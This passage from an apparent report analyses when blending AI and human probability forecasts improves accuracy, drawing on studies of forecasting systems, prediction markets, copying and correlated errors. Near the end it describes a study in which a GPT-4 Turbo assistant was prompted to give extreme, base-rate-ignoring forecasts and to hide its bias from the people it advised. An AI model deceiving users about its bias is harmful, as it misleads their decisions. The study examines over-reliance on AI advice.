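These scores imply a D of about 0.056, a typical gap of 24 points. With Δ = 0.030, the best weight is 0.23, though rounding in the published scores could put it anywhere between 0.20 and 0.26. The weight tuned on old questions was therefore close to the best one for the new questions. It captured nearly all of the possible improvement over the crowd alone, which was only about 0.003. An equal average would have scored 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd.

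The most useful result for someone considering blending as a hedge comes from a side experiment. Halawi and colleagues removed the system's news search and its fine-tuning (extra training on examples of good forecasts), leaving GPT-4 with little more than a good prompt. Its score worsened to 0.206, and the blend's worsened to 0.150. If the model's weight was still a fifth, giving that much weight to a forecaster much worse than the crowd made the blend's score only 0.001 worse than the crowd's. The figures then imply a D of about 0.065, barely larger than the skill gap of 0.057, so the best weight was under 0.1. The measured loss is far smaller than the ceiling calculated for the 2023 tournament because the weak model's errors partly offset the crowd's.

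There is no sign that fine-tuning reduced the system's disagreement with the crowd. The version without fine-tuning, which still read the news, scored 0.186 alone and 0.148 in the blend, which implies a D of about 0.053. Fine-tuning could have made the system less useful in a blend because the researchers trained it only on outputs that had beaten the crowd and differed from it by no more than 15 points. A model that learns to stay near the crowd has less to add to it.

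The system did better relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure. On questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the crowd scored 0.240, the system 0.238, and an equal average of the two 0.233. The implied D is about 0.024, and the best weight on the system is just over one half. Averaging improved on the crowd's score by 0.007, more than twice the gain over all questions. A crowd that scores 0.240 is hardly more accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, so averaging in a second weak forecast can improve on it.

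Giving the AI much more weight whenever the crowd is unsure would be risky. The system beat the unsure crowd by 0.047 on the earlier set of questions, where the researchers first noticed the pattern, but by only 0.002 on the test questions. With a D of 0.024, a lead of 0.047 would have justified ignoring the crowd, but a forecaster who did so on the test questions would have scored 0.238 and lost most of the available gain. The skill gap also varied by subject, from 0.004 on sports to 0.075 on arts and recreation, although Halawi and colleagues warn that some of this variation could be noise.

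The other gain came in a test with stronger human forecasts. Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater took 322 contracts from a prediction market that resolved in April and May 2025. They kept actively traded contracts on politics, economics and technology, and left out sports and weather. Forecasting each contract on five dates gave 1,610 questions. The market price scored 0.1106 and their system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.1258.

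Unlike Halawi's team, who fixed the weight in advance, they used a regression to find the two non-negative weights, summing to 1, that gave the lowest Brier score. The AI's weight was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. They then refitted the weights with each question left out in turn and scored the blend on the missing question, so that it was never judged on a question that had helped set its weights. The blend's Brier score was 0.106, better than that of the market or the AI.

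The fitted weight and the skill gap of 0.0152 imply a D of about 0.045. As a check, the blend's score implies about 0.044. The typical gap between the AI and the market was thus around 21 points, a little smaller than in the 2024 study. The skill gap was only half as large, so the best weight for the AI was a third, compared with less than a quarter in the 2024 study.

Although the interval on the weight is wide, the blend would have scored about 0.107 at either w = 0.2 or w = 0.5, so almost any sensible weight would have kept most of the gain.

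### A market that four models could not improve

More recent models do not always repeat these gains. Tao and colleagues, whose blend with a market price was the earlier example of a possible negative weight, opened their first batch of questions on 14 September 2026. It contained 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within 14 days and priced between 10% and 90% at the start. The researchers could score 144 of them. Four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) read the same stored search results, from which the researchers had removed anything that showed the question's price.

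On each question's final forecast, the four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 and the market scored 0.176, where lower is better. The average of the four models was no better than the best one, so it trailed the market by at least 0.041. Giving that average a fifth of the weight in a blend with the market made the forecast worse than the market alone.

This result limits the best weight even if we don't know D. Any weight up to twice the best one beats the humans, and a weight of 0.2 already does worse than they do, so the best weight must be below 0.1 and may be zero. It also means that the disagreement, D, was less than 1.25 times the skill gap, compared with nearly twice the gap in the 2024 study.

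The models lost to the market by somewhat more than Halawi's system lost to its crowd, but that is only part of the explanation. Their disagreement with the market was also less useful. Tao and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration and resolution, which here means the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. The models' average was as well calibrated as the market and its forecasts were as spread out, but its resolution was only about half the market's, so much of its distance from the market price was noise.

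One of their examples, a question about whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week, shows how this can happen. Every search service returned projections of 46,000 or less, while the market put the chance of exceeding 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. Traders were presumably watching sales or streaming data that the searches never reached, and a forecaster with only part of the market's information has little basis for correcting the market. Tao's team used a model that knew the outcomes to diagnose the cases where the forecasts trailed the market badly. The model attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misread evidence. Knowing the outcome may make the missing fact too easy to find, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

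On standard sports contracts, which made up more than half of the data, the models came within 0.004 of the market. Sports was also among the categories where Halawi's system came closest to its crowd in 2024. With a gap that small, giving the models a weight of 0.2 would help as long as they typically differed from the market by more than about 7 points. The blend failed overall, but that result averages subjects where a modest AI weight may have been harmless or useful with subjects, such as album sales and review scores, where it clearly hurt.

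The result is also weak evidence about the best AI forecasters of 2026. The four models used search results from queries they hadn't written, in a simple set-up designed for fair comparison. The systems at the top of the Metaculus and ForecastBench leaderboards do their own research and often combine many runs.

### Evidence from questions that had already resolved

Both successful blends were tested on questions whose outcomes were already known when the AI made its forecasts. The researchers asked the AI to forecast as of an earlier date and restricted its search to articles from before then. This lets a team test hundreds of questions without waiting for the outcomes, but if the search returns a later article, the AI can read the result and appear to have spotted the market's mistake. A few such cases could produce a gain as small as 0.003 or 0.005.

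Tao and colleagues tested how well search date filters keep out later information. After 60 of their questions had settled, they repeated the same searches with the search services' date filters on. Gemini had scored 0.224 with evidence collected before settlement. With the filtered evidence, it scored 0.137 using one service and 0.080 using another. Both scores are too low to be believable as forecasting, yet they would have appeared to clearly beat the market. The leaks typically came from pages that keep an early date while their contents change, such as a match preview that a website later rewrites as a match report.

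Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing every suspicious response changed the system's Brier score by less than 0.001. That is reassuring, but the check covered ForecastBench questions, not the market questions where the blend succeeded. Halawi's team searched historical news articles, which are probably less likely than web pages in general to be changed without notice, although articles can also change after publication.

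A little live evidence favours the AI. In August 2025, Alur's team had the AIA Forecaster answer questions on open markets without seeing the prices, and 64 of those markets had closed by 26 August. The AI scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111 (lower is better). The team did not publish a blend, but because Δ was negative, any positive AI weight would have improved on the market. However, 64 markets were too few to tell the AI and the market apart statistically.

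### Leaving the averaging to the model

An alternative to averaging is to show the AI the human forecast and let it decide how far to adjust its own. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4 and Claude 2 on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Each model gave a forecast, was shown the human crowd's median, and then gave a second forecast. The researchers told each model in the prompt that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong, and asked it to balance the two risks.

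| | Model alone | After seeing the human median | Simple average with the human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved a great deal, but both would have improved more by taking the midpoint between their first forecast and the crowd's. They did sensibly move further when their first forecast was further from the crowd's, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the gap and the move. The midpoint may have done better because the models moved too little overall or because they moved by the wrong amount on particular questions, but the average scores can't distinguish between the two.

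The difference of 0.01 is statistically significant in the paper (p = 0.011 for GPT-4 and 0.001 for Claude 2), but the tests treat three runs of a model on one question as separate observations. The three runs share the same outcome and the same human median, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The models are also old, and a 2026 model might weigh a crowd forecast better. In a more recent test, though, Tao's team showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market's quotes and let it trade. The model kept about half of its disagreement with the market and still scored 0.010 worse than the price.

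Schoenegger and colleagues do not report the human median's score for this part of the study, so we can't directly check whether the simple averages beat it. They say only that these medians were more accurate than the ones they had used earlier in the paper, which scored 0.19, because the human forecasters had had more time. By the identity, if GPT-4's D was about 0.056, as it was for Halawi's system, the human median scored about 0.12, and averaging in GPT-4 made it slightly worse. The average beat the humans only if D was above about 0.08, a typical gap of 28 points. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, either is possible. The experiment is good evidence that human forecasts help language models, but it doesn't show whether these models helped the humans.

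The earlier part of the paper compared the median forecast of twelve language models with that of a human crowd on the same 31 questions, in a tournament with 925 human participants. The models' median scored 0.20 and the humans' 0.19. The researchers did not blend the two medians, but with a skill gap of 0.01, an equal average would have beaten the humans if D was above 0.02, which is a typical difference of 14 points between the two forecasts. The true skill gap could be larger, because a follow-up test established only that the two crowds were within 0.081 of each other. With a gap of 0.08, an equal average would beat the humans only if D were above 0.16.

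### When the AI is the better forecaster

In all but a few of these comparisons, the humans forecast better than the AI, and blending was a way to get some value from the weaker AI. When the AI is the better forecaster, the same blend is less accurate than the AI alone. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a forecasting tournament on 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each language model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and its choices produced a ranking by expected funds raised. The human forecasters were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBA training.

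The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and final orders, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The humans scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. No combination of humans and AI beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

The blend identity doesn't apply, because these are rankings and not probabilities, but a similar calculation does. If one averages two rankings whose correlations with the truth are r₁ and r₂, and whose correlation with each other is ρ, the average has a correlation with the truth of about

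(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2ρ)

The best model scored 0.74 and the best human 0.45, so their average beats the model only if the correlation between their rankings, ρ, is below about 0.29. Two rankings that track the truth this well would have a correlation of about 0.33 even if their errors were unrelated, and their average would then score about 0.73, just below the model. An equal average could easily fail here even though the best human's ranking contained useful information. A smaller human weight would have had a better chance, since some positive weight helps whenever ρ is below about 0.61.

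These results don't count against blending as a hedge, because nobody knew before the projects closed that Gemini would come first or that the models as a group would beat the managers. An investor who averaged the best human's ranking with Gemini's would have raised the correlation from 0.45 to perhaps 0.73, only slightly below Gemini's alone. Comparing any blend with "the best model" is also unfair, because that model was picked after the results were in. With only 30 projects, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.87 for Gemini's correlation, without adjusting for its being the best of many entrants.

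In a similar case from the Bridgewater paper, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 and the market 0.097 on the 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets. The AI had seen the market price, so its forecast already included part of the human one. The regression gave the AI a weight of 0.87, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00. On questions left out of the regression, the blend scored 0.079, worse than the AI alone.

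A blend with the best weight can't be worse than the AI alone, since the AI can always be given a weight of 1. The loss of 0.004 came from having to estimate the weight from 76 questions. By the identity, even with a perfect weight, the market's share could have improved on the AI by only about 0.0005, so the loss from estimating the weight was several times larger than the possible gain.

### How large the gains are, and how many questions it takes to see them

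The studies used different weights, which makes their blends hard to compare. The identity can put them on the same footing by showing what an AI weight of 0.2 or 0.5 would have done in each. Negative numbers mean that the blend beat the humans:

| AI forecaster | Skill gap Δ | Disagreement D | Change in score at w = 0.2 | Change in score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 tournament | 0.13 | unknown | at most +0.021 | at most +0.057 |
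| GPT-4 system with news, 2024 | 0.030 | 0.056 | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| The same system, crowd between 30% and 70% | −0.002 | 0.024 | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| GPT-4 without news, 2024 | 0.057 | 0.065 | +0.001 | +0.012 |
| AIA Forecaster against active markets, 2025 | 0.015 | 0.044 | −0.004 | −0.003 |
| Average of four models, September 2026 | at least 0.041 | below 1.25Δ | slightly worse | at least +0.007 |

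The AI's own score is a poor guide to whether adding its forecast helps. GPT-4 helped most when the crowd was unsure, even though its score there, 0.238, was its worst in the table. The ratio of the skill gap Δ to D is a much better guide. Giving the AI a fifth of the weight improved the forecast where Δ was about half of D or less, but did slight harm where Δ was close to D or above it.

Raising the AI's weight from w = 0.2 to w = 0.5 made little difference when the AI was good but a large difference when it was bad. At w = 0.5, the 2024 system without news would have worsened the crowd's score by 0.012, about twelve times as much as at w = 0.2.

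Halawi's blend improved on the crowd by only 2%, and Alur's improved on the market by only about 4%. Neither paper gives a margin of error for the improvement itself, but we can estimate a rough one. On a single question, the blend's score differs from the humans' mostly because of the term 2w(h − y)(a − h) in the expansion behind the identity. In the 2024 study, the typical human error was about 0.39 and the typical disagreement was 0.24, so with w = 0.2 this term is typically about 0.037 in either direction. Averaged over n independent questions, its standard error is 0.037/√n.

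A gain of 0.003 reaches two standard errors at about 600 questions. Halawi's team had 914, so their gain passes that threshold, though not by a wide margin, and is probably real if nothing leaked. Alur's team had 1,610 questions, which came from 322 contracts, each with one outcome and five forecast dates. Their gain is about four standard errors if all the questions are independent, but less than two if the five dates for each contract add no information beyond a single date. The true figure must lie between the two. The interval around the AI's weight is also too narrow if the calculation treated the five dates as separate evidence.

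A skill gap estimated from a small sample can also be badly wrong. In the 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did worse than the crowd by 0.13 over 23 questions. Schoenegger's second team again tested GPT-4 without web access in the next tournament on the same platform. It scored 0.15 against the human median's 0.19, a skill gap of −0.04 over 31 questions. The prompts were similar and the model had changed little, if at all. Most of the change in the gap came from the human score, which worsened from 0.07 to 0.19, probably because the questions were harder. Anyone who had set GPT-4's weight from the first tournament alone would have given it zero weight in the second, even though it did better than the human median there.

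A fund that resolves 30 questions a year would need about 20 years of its own results to confirm a gain of 0.003. It would detect a failure as large as GPT-4's in 2023 much sooner, since GPT-4's deficit against the crowd was statistically significant after those 23 questions (p = 0.003).

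## When human and AI errors are not independent

Averaging protects the pension fund when one forecaster is right where the other is wrong. If both make the same mistake, the average repeats it. Suppose the fund's AI had seen the crowd's 80% before answering, and had said 78% instead of 5%. With an AI weight of 0.2, the results would be:

| AI forecast | Blend | Disagreement D | Blend's Brier score if the agreement survives | Blend's Brier score if it lapses |
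|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, made alone | 65% | 0.5625 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 78%, after seeing the crowd's 80% | 79.6% | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 80%, copied outright | 80% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the AI copies the crowd's forecast, the blend scores the same as the crowd alone, so the fund is as exposed to the crowd's mistakes as before.

To see how copying weakens a blend, let a₀ be the forecast the AI would make alone and h the human forecast. If the AI moves a fraction c of the way towards the humans, the disagreement shrinks from its original value to (1 − c)² times that value, and the blend becomes

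h + w(1 − c)(a₀ − h)

If the fund gives the AI's forecast a weight of w, the AI's own opinion therefore gets a weight of only w(1 − c). In Tao's trading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept about half of its disagreement with the market after seeing the quotes, so a nominal weight of 0.2 would have given its own view a weight of only about 0.1.

D can be low even if neither forecaster copied the other, because two forecasters who work alone will agree when both know that an event is nearly certain. On ForecastBench, about half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, according to Dominus, and any competent forecaster would come close to the price on those. The fund can't tell from D whether the two forecasters agree because both are right, because one copied the other or because the same source misled them, so it needs to know how each forecast was made.

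### When the AI sees the crowd's number

Alur and colleagues measured the effect of showing an AI the market price. They ran their forecaster on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, with and without search and with and without the price. They also blocked the largest prediction-market sites, to keep searches from turning up the price. The Brier scores were:

| | Price withheld | Price shown |
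|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Seeing it improved the model without search to 0.103, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored better. Someone who saw only the 0.103 could easily credit the model with accuracy that came from the price. An equal average of the price and the forecast the model made without seeing it would have scored 0.106 − D/4, where D is the mean squared difference between the two. That beats 0.103 if they typically differed by more than about 11 points.

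The version with search had already beaten the price without seeing it, so its forecasts probably contained information that the price did not. But a difference of 0.01 over 76 questions could be chance.

ForecastBench's tournament includes the market price in every prompt, so entries could copy it on a large scale. Dominus found that, of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate a margin of error.

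A flaw in the method makes the entries look worse than they were. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price entrants were given, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that simply copied the price it was given would therefore trail the benchmark by about 0.008 and, with enough questions, could count as significantly worse. Dominus discloses the gap and also makes the fairer comparison, in which 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than the price they had seen. That comparison has no significance test, so some entries will have scored above or below the price by luck.

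The larger problem is that the analysis measures only the skill gap Δ, while a blend helps only if Δ is smaller than D. An entry can be less accurate than the price and still improve it when the two are blended, as the AIA Forecaster did on active markets. The 442 entries may include both copies of the price with added noise and independent forecasts with useful corrections.

Dominus reports that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and 9 had one above 0.99. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a point of a market price on 67% of questions. As Dominus points out, a close match to the market doesn't show how an entrant arrived at a forecast, and the many near-certain questions inflate the resemblance. The paired runs of ForecastBench's own models are better evidence of cause, because only the prompt changed. Adding the price improved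 the score in 29 of 30 runs. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts, so anyone could calculate each entry's D and best weight.

### When the humans see the AI's number

People can also copy the AI. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 26 three-person teams forecast live Polymarket contracts, and 14 of the teams had access to a language model. The study grouped the people with access by how they used the model, and one group, the "Automators", adopted its answer with little reasoning of their own.

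This makes the "human forecast" partly an AI forecast, whether or not it makes people more accurate. Suppose the fund uses the crowd's mean, and 30% of the crowd copy the same AI that the fund plans to blend in. At w = 0.2, the AI's true share of the blend is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The ceiling on the log-score loss is still 0.22 relative to the crowd's published forecast, but it rises to 0.58 relative to the mean forecast of the other 70%. A median would be less affected by a few copiers than a mean is.

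Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this kind of influence on Metaculus. He checked whether the crowd had moved towards language models' forecasts on 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd had moved that way, but also towards the eventual outcomes, as it should when news arrives. After he controlled for that, the remaining movement was about 2% of the distance to the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%.

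This result is only weakly reassuring. Spiro estimates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured. The "after" forecasts date from about February 2023, when few people could have been using ChatGPT to forecast, and the models' forecasts came from systems released later. Metaculus users are also unusually experienced. We can therefore infer little from the result about a crowd recruited in 2026, whose members can all ask a much better model.

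### Errors from the same sources

Humans and AI can make the same mistake without seeing each other's forecasts, because they read the same news. Suppose the crowd and the AI both give the trade agreement an 80% chance of renewal after reading one optimistic article. A plain average stays at 80%, but treating the matching forecasts as confirmation makes the blend overconfident. If each forecaster had started from even odds and found separate evidence worth 4 to 1, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. Because they share one article, the blend should stay at 80%. If a fund moved to 94% and the agreement lapsed, its Brier score would be 0.89 instead of 0.64, where lower is better. Extremizing a blend, or moving it further from 50%, makes sense only to the extent that the humans and the AI have different information.

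Training can also give humans and AI the same errors, since language models learn from what people write. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the probability of events in much the same subjects as language models do, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject categories. He concludes that the models inherited human biases. That is plausible, but five categories are very few (p = 0.053), and he measured both biases against largely the same outcomes. If unusually few of the technology questions resolved yes, both the crowd and the models would seem to overestimate the probability of technology events.

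Most measurements of correlated errors define an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters' errors can be correlated simply because they share the same outcome. Suppose two strangers forecast the probability of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, one always saying 50% and the other always 55%. Their errors are −0.50 and −0.45 on heads, and 0.50 and 0.55 on tails. These errors are perfectly correlated, although neither person copied or misread anything. Some correlation is unavoidable whenever the future is uncertain, so a high correlation does not by itself show a shared mistake.

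How much shared error can the fund tolerate in an AI with no record? Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker in almost exactly this position, who knows how the AI's forecasts relate to the humans' but not how they relate to the truth. In their model, each forecast is a noisy measurement of some true quantity. The decision-maker assumes only that the AI's covariance with the truth (how strongly the two move together) is at least δ, and that the covariance between the AI's errors and the humans' is at most γ. Some fixed use of the AI's forecast is then guaranteed to reduce the squared error exactly when

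γ < δ × (variance of the human errors ÷ variance of the human forecasts)

If the errors are unrelated, γ is zero and any positive δ is enough. If error makes up a tenth of the variance in the human forecasts, γ must be below a tenth of δ. So the more accurate the human forecasts are, the less shared error the guarantee allows. An AI that fails the condition may still help, but nobody can guarantee that in advance.

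Byun and Wilder's data are less convincing than the theorem. They report a correlation of 0.96 between human errors and GPT-5's on ForecastBench, but they also report a mean squared error of 0.514 for the humans. That is about twice the error from forecasting 50% on every question, so something is probably wrong with the data or the scoring.

Their other test used human and AI predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.22, and prompting GPT-5 to reason as a contrarian changed it to −0.34. The contrarian version was less accurate alone, with a squared error of 0.0351 instead of 0.0285, but combining it with the human predictions gave a slightly lower error (0.0049 instead of 0.0051). This illustrates how a less accurate forecaster can be more useful in combination, though the difference is tiny and this was the only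 case in which any of their prompts made the correlation negative.

### More models, but few more opinions

A fund worried about relying on one AI might use several. How much this helps depends on how different they are. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has the same disagreement D, the score of their average is

individual score − (1 − 1/n) × D/2

Two forecasters give half of the possible improvement, four give three quarters, and ten give nine tenths. The total improvement is at most D/2, so adding more forecasters that resemble each other soon helps little.

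Runs of a single system differ least. When Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs of their system, the Brier score improved from 0.1182 to 0.1140, which implies a D of about 0.009 and a typical gap of 10 points between runs. Different companies' models differ more, though Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and concluded that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise".

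That is too strong, because the shared outcomes account for part of the 0.77. His figures imply that even the most similar pair, GPT-4o and Claude, typically differed by about 25 points, roughly as much as Halawi's system differed from its crowd. The average of all three models would have scored about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of them. But the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, so adding the other two models to Claude would have closed only a small part of the gap with the crowd.

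*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem of shared outcomes by counting how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The overlap was greater between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. A fund that picks the top few models on a leaderboard may therefore be choosing the ones most likely to make the same errors.

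Two papers from 2026 examined which models are worth adding to a crowd of models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave 15 models without search 254 questions from the play-money market Manifold. Many of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so Douven separately analyzed 94 that had resolved after every model's cutoff. On the original 208-question set, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than that of the ten large commercial models. The difference was only 8.9% on the 94 later questions, probably because much of the apparent skill on the original set was memory of the outcomes.

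A fund that uses old questions to decide how much weight to give the AI could be misled if the outcomes were in the AI's training data or search results. The AI's apparent corrections to the human forecast would then disappear on new questions.

Douven then trained a logistic regression to combine the 15 forecasts. The weights it gave the models had almost no relation to their accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.08) and a moderate relation to how independent their errors were (0.48). He takes this as evidence that the combination gains from diversity. With only 15 models, though, 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the regression may instead have gained by pulling the forecasts toward 50%. On the clean questions, a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the simple average (0.313) and every individual model (all worse than 0.264).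 The regression scored only slightly better than that, at 0.241.

A two-model formula that Douven extracted from a neural network scored 0.243, but it can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. Most of its advantage over the simple average could come from moving forecasts towards 50%.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They sorted 70 ForecastBench entries into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, and fitted weights for 1,121 pairs, leaving out each group's best model. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model. But they identified the successful pairs using the test results, and a group with dozens of pairs is likely to contain one that succeeds by luck. Of all the pairs, 28% succeeded with fitted weights and 6% with a simple average.

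The simple average beat both of its members in 66% of pairs, which is the more useful result for someone who has no track record to fit weights on. The number of successful groups rose from 11 with two models to 12 with three, then returned to 11 with four or five. Peng and colleagues also cite Jeddi and colleagues (2026), who found that more accurate language models make forecasts that are more correlated with those of human crowds. Some of that correlation comes from two good forecasters converging on the truth, but it means D may shrink as AI improves.

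The Metaculus tournament shows the same limit with complete forecasting systems. Going from two spring bots to ten changed the team's score against the Pros very little, and the highest estimate was for a team of four. Beyond ten, the results got worse until they levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus added bots in order of their scores, best first, so the larger teams had weaker members as well as similar ones, and the decline can't be attributed to dependence alone. Still, combining all 173 bots was clearly less useful than combining 173 independent forecasts would have been.

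Shared prompts and news sources are obvious reasons for the bots to resemble each other. Metaculus gave its 65 in-house bots the same prompt, and the twelve best all got their news from one service, AskNews. The tournament's winner and the best open-source bot also used AskNews. The open-source bot's developer included Grok specifically because its forecasts correlated less with those of other models.

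Adding people may bring more variety than adding another model. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that mixed groups of humans and language models did better than groups of either alone, because the models were individually more accurate and the humans were more diverse.

### Keeping the forecasts separate

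The simplest safeguard is to collect the human forecasts first and hide them from the AI. Metaculus hides its Pros' forecasts from the bots for this reason. This works only if the AI can't find similar forecasts elsewhere, so an AI with web access should also be blocked from prediction-market sites, as in Alur's test. Even then, it may find the odds quoted in a news article. The humans should also commit to their forecasts before they see the AI's, and say whether they consulted a language model.

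Hiding the human forecast makes the AI less accurate. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 with the market price and 0.085 without it (lower is better). The fund can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by getting two forecasts from the AI, first without the crowd's number and then with it, and keeping both. The first is the independent forecast for the blend. Comparing the two shows how much the AI copies the crowd, and the fund can do this before any questions resolve. If the AI forecasts 5% alone and 65% after seeing the crowd's 80%, it has moved four fifths of the way to the crowd's number. Using the second forecast at w = 0.2 would then give the AI's independent forecast a weight of only 0.04.

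The fund should also log what evidence the crowd and the AI each saw, and when. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations of multiple AI agents report how much their evidence overlaps. It cites work in which agents revised their forecasts more when each had different evidence than when all had the same evidence. The fund could apply this by having its AI read sources that the crowd is unlikely to read, such as foreign-language coverage of the trade agreement.

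The date of a forecast matters as much as its sources. On ForecastBench, ten days of news improved the market price's Brier score by 0.008, more than the gain from blending in either of the successful experiments. An AI that forecasts a week after the humans can seem to add insight when it has only read more recent news.

Once questions resolve, the fund can measure what the AI adds beyond the human forecast. The best weight from the blend identity can also be written as

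w\* = average of (y − h)(a − h) ÷ D

where y is the outcome and a the AI's forecast. This is the slope from a regression of the humans' misses on the AI's disagreements with them, so an AI that scores well by repeating the crowd gets no credit for it.

The regression also shows why an AI that copies the humans is hard to evaluate. The standard error of the slope is roughly the typical human error divided by the product of the typical disagreement and the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the humans' Brier score is 0.11, so their typical error is 0.33, and 300 questions have resolved. If the AI typically differs from the humans by 20 percentage points, the fund can estimate the best weight to within about 0.1 either way. If it differs by only 2 points, the margin is about 0.95, which covers almost every possible weight. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 27,000 questions.

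## Language models as assistants to human forecasters

The pension fund could show an analyst the AI's forecast and reasoning and ask for one final probability, instead of using a formula. The analyst then sets a new weight for the AI on every question, usually without thinking of it as a weight.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice measure that weight by comparing a person's forecasts before and after the advice:

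**weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)**

If the analyst starts at 80%, sees the AI's 5% and settles on 65%, the forecast has moved 15 of a possible 75 points, so the weight of advice is 0.2. On a single question, this equals the AI weight w. The measure becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the initial forecast. For example, someone who moves from 80% to 84% after seeing 81% has a weight of advice of 4.

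*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance (following unhelpful advice) from under-reliance (ignoring helpful advice). When the advice is a probability, a single outcome can't show which occurred, because events with a true chance of 5% do sometimes happen. Over many questions, an analyst over-relies on the AI if they typically give it more than the best weight, w\*, and under-relies if they typically give it less.

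In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast quantities for an imaginary city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The average weight of advice was 0.38 for advice labelled as coming from an in-house AI, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. But fitting one weight to all the answers for each label gave 0.65 for the in-house AI and 0.55 for both the personal assistant and the human expert.

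The fitted weights are higher because they are influenced more by cases where the initial forecast and the advice are far apart. Suppose an analyst moves 2 points towards advice that is 10 points away, and 49 points towards advice that is 70 points away. The two weights, 0.2 and 0.7, average 0.45, but the fitted weight is 0.69. The Brier score also squares distances, so the fitted weight is the better guide to how much a bad adviser could worsen the analyst's score.

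By that measure, participants gave a single adviser more than half the weight. They had some reason to, because they saw the outcome after each of these rounds and the advice made their forecasts more accurate. The researchers had written the advice beforehand, so participants weren't responding to a real model's arguments.

In another part of the game, participants could see the personal AI's number only by typing a code before time ran out. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code, and 20 of the 69 participants never did. An office's average weight on the AI could likewise hide the difference between analysts who never look at it and those who rely on it heavily.

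### A deliberately bad assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) came close to testing how much damage a bad AI adviser does. They recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and analysed the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assistant at least once. Each person answered six questions about the end of December: the Dow Jones Transportation Average, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, the Bitcoin network's hash rate (its total computing power), the number of commercial flights in operation, the number of new AI papers and the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. The researchers assigned people at random to three groups:

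- The superforecasting group used GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt that described the habits of top human forecasters, such as starting from base rates.
- The noisy group used the same model with a prompt to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and hide its bias from the user.
- The control group used an older and weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to forecast.

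When the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the noisy assistant's were too high on all six questions, by 13% for the Dow Jones average and by 471% for migrants. The superforecasting assistant's errors ranged from 4% to 55%.

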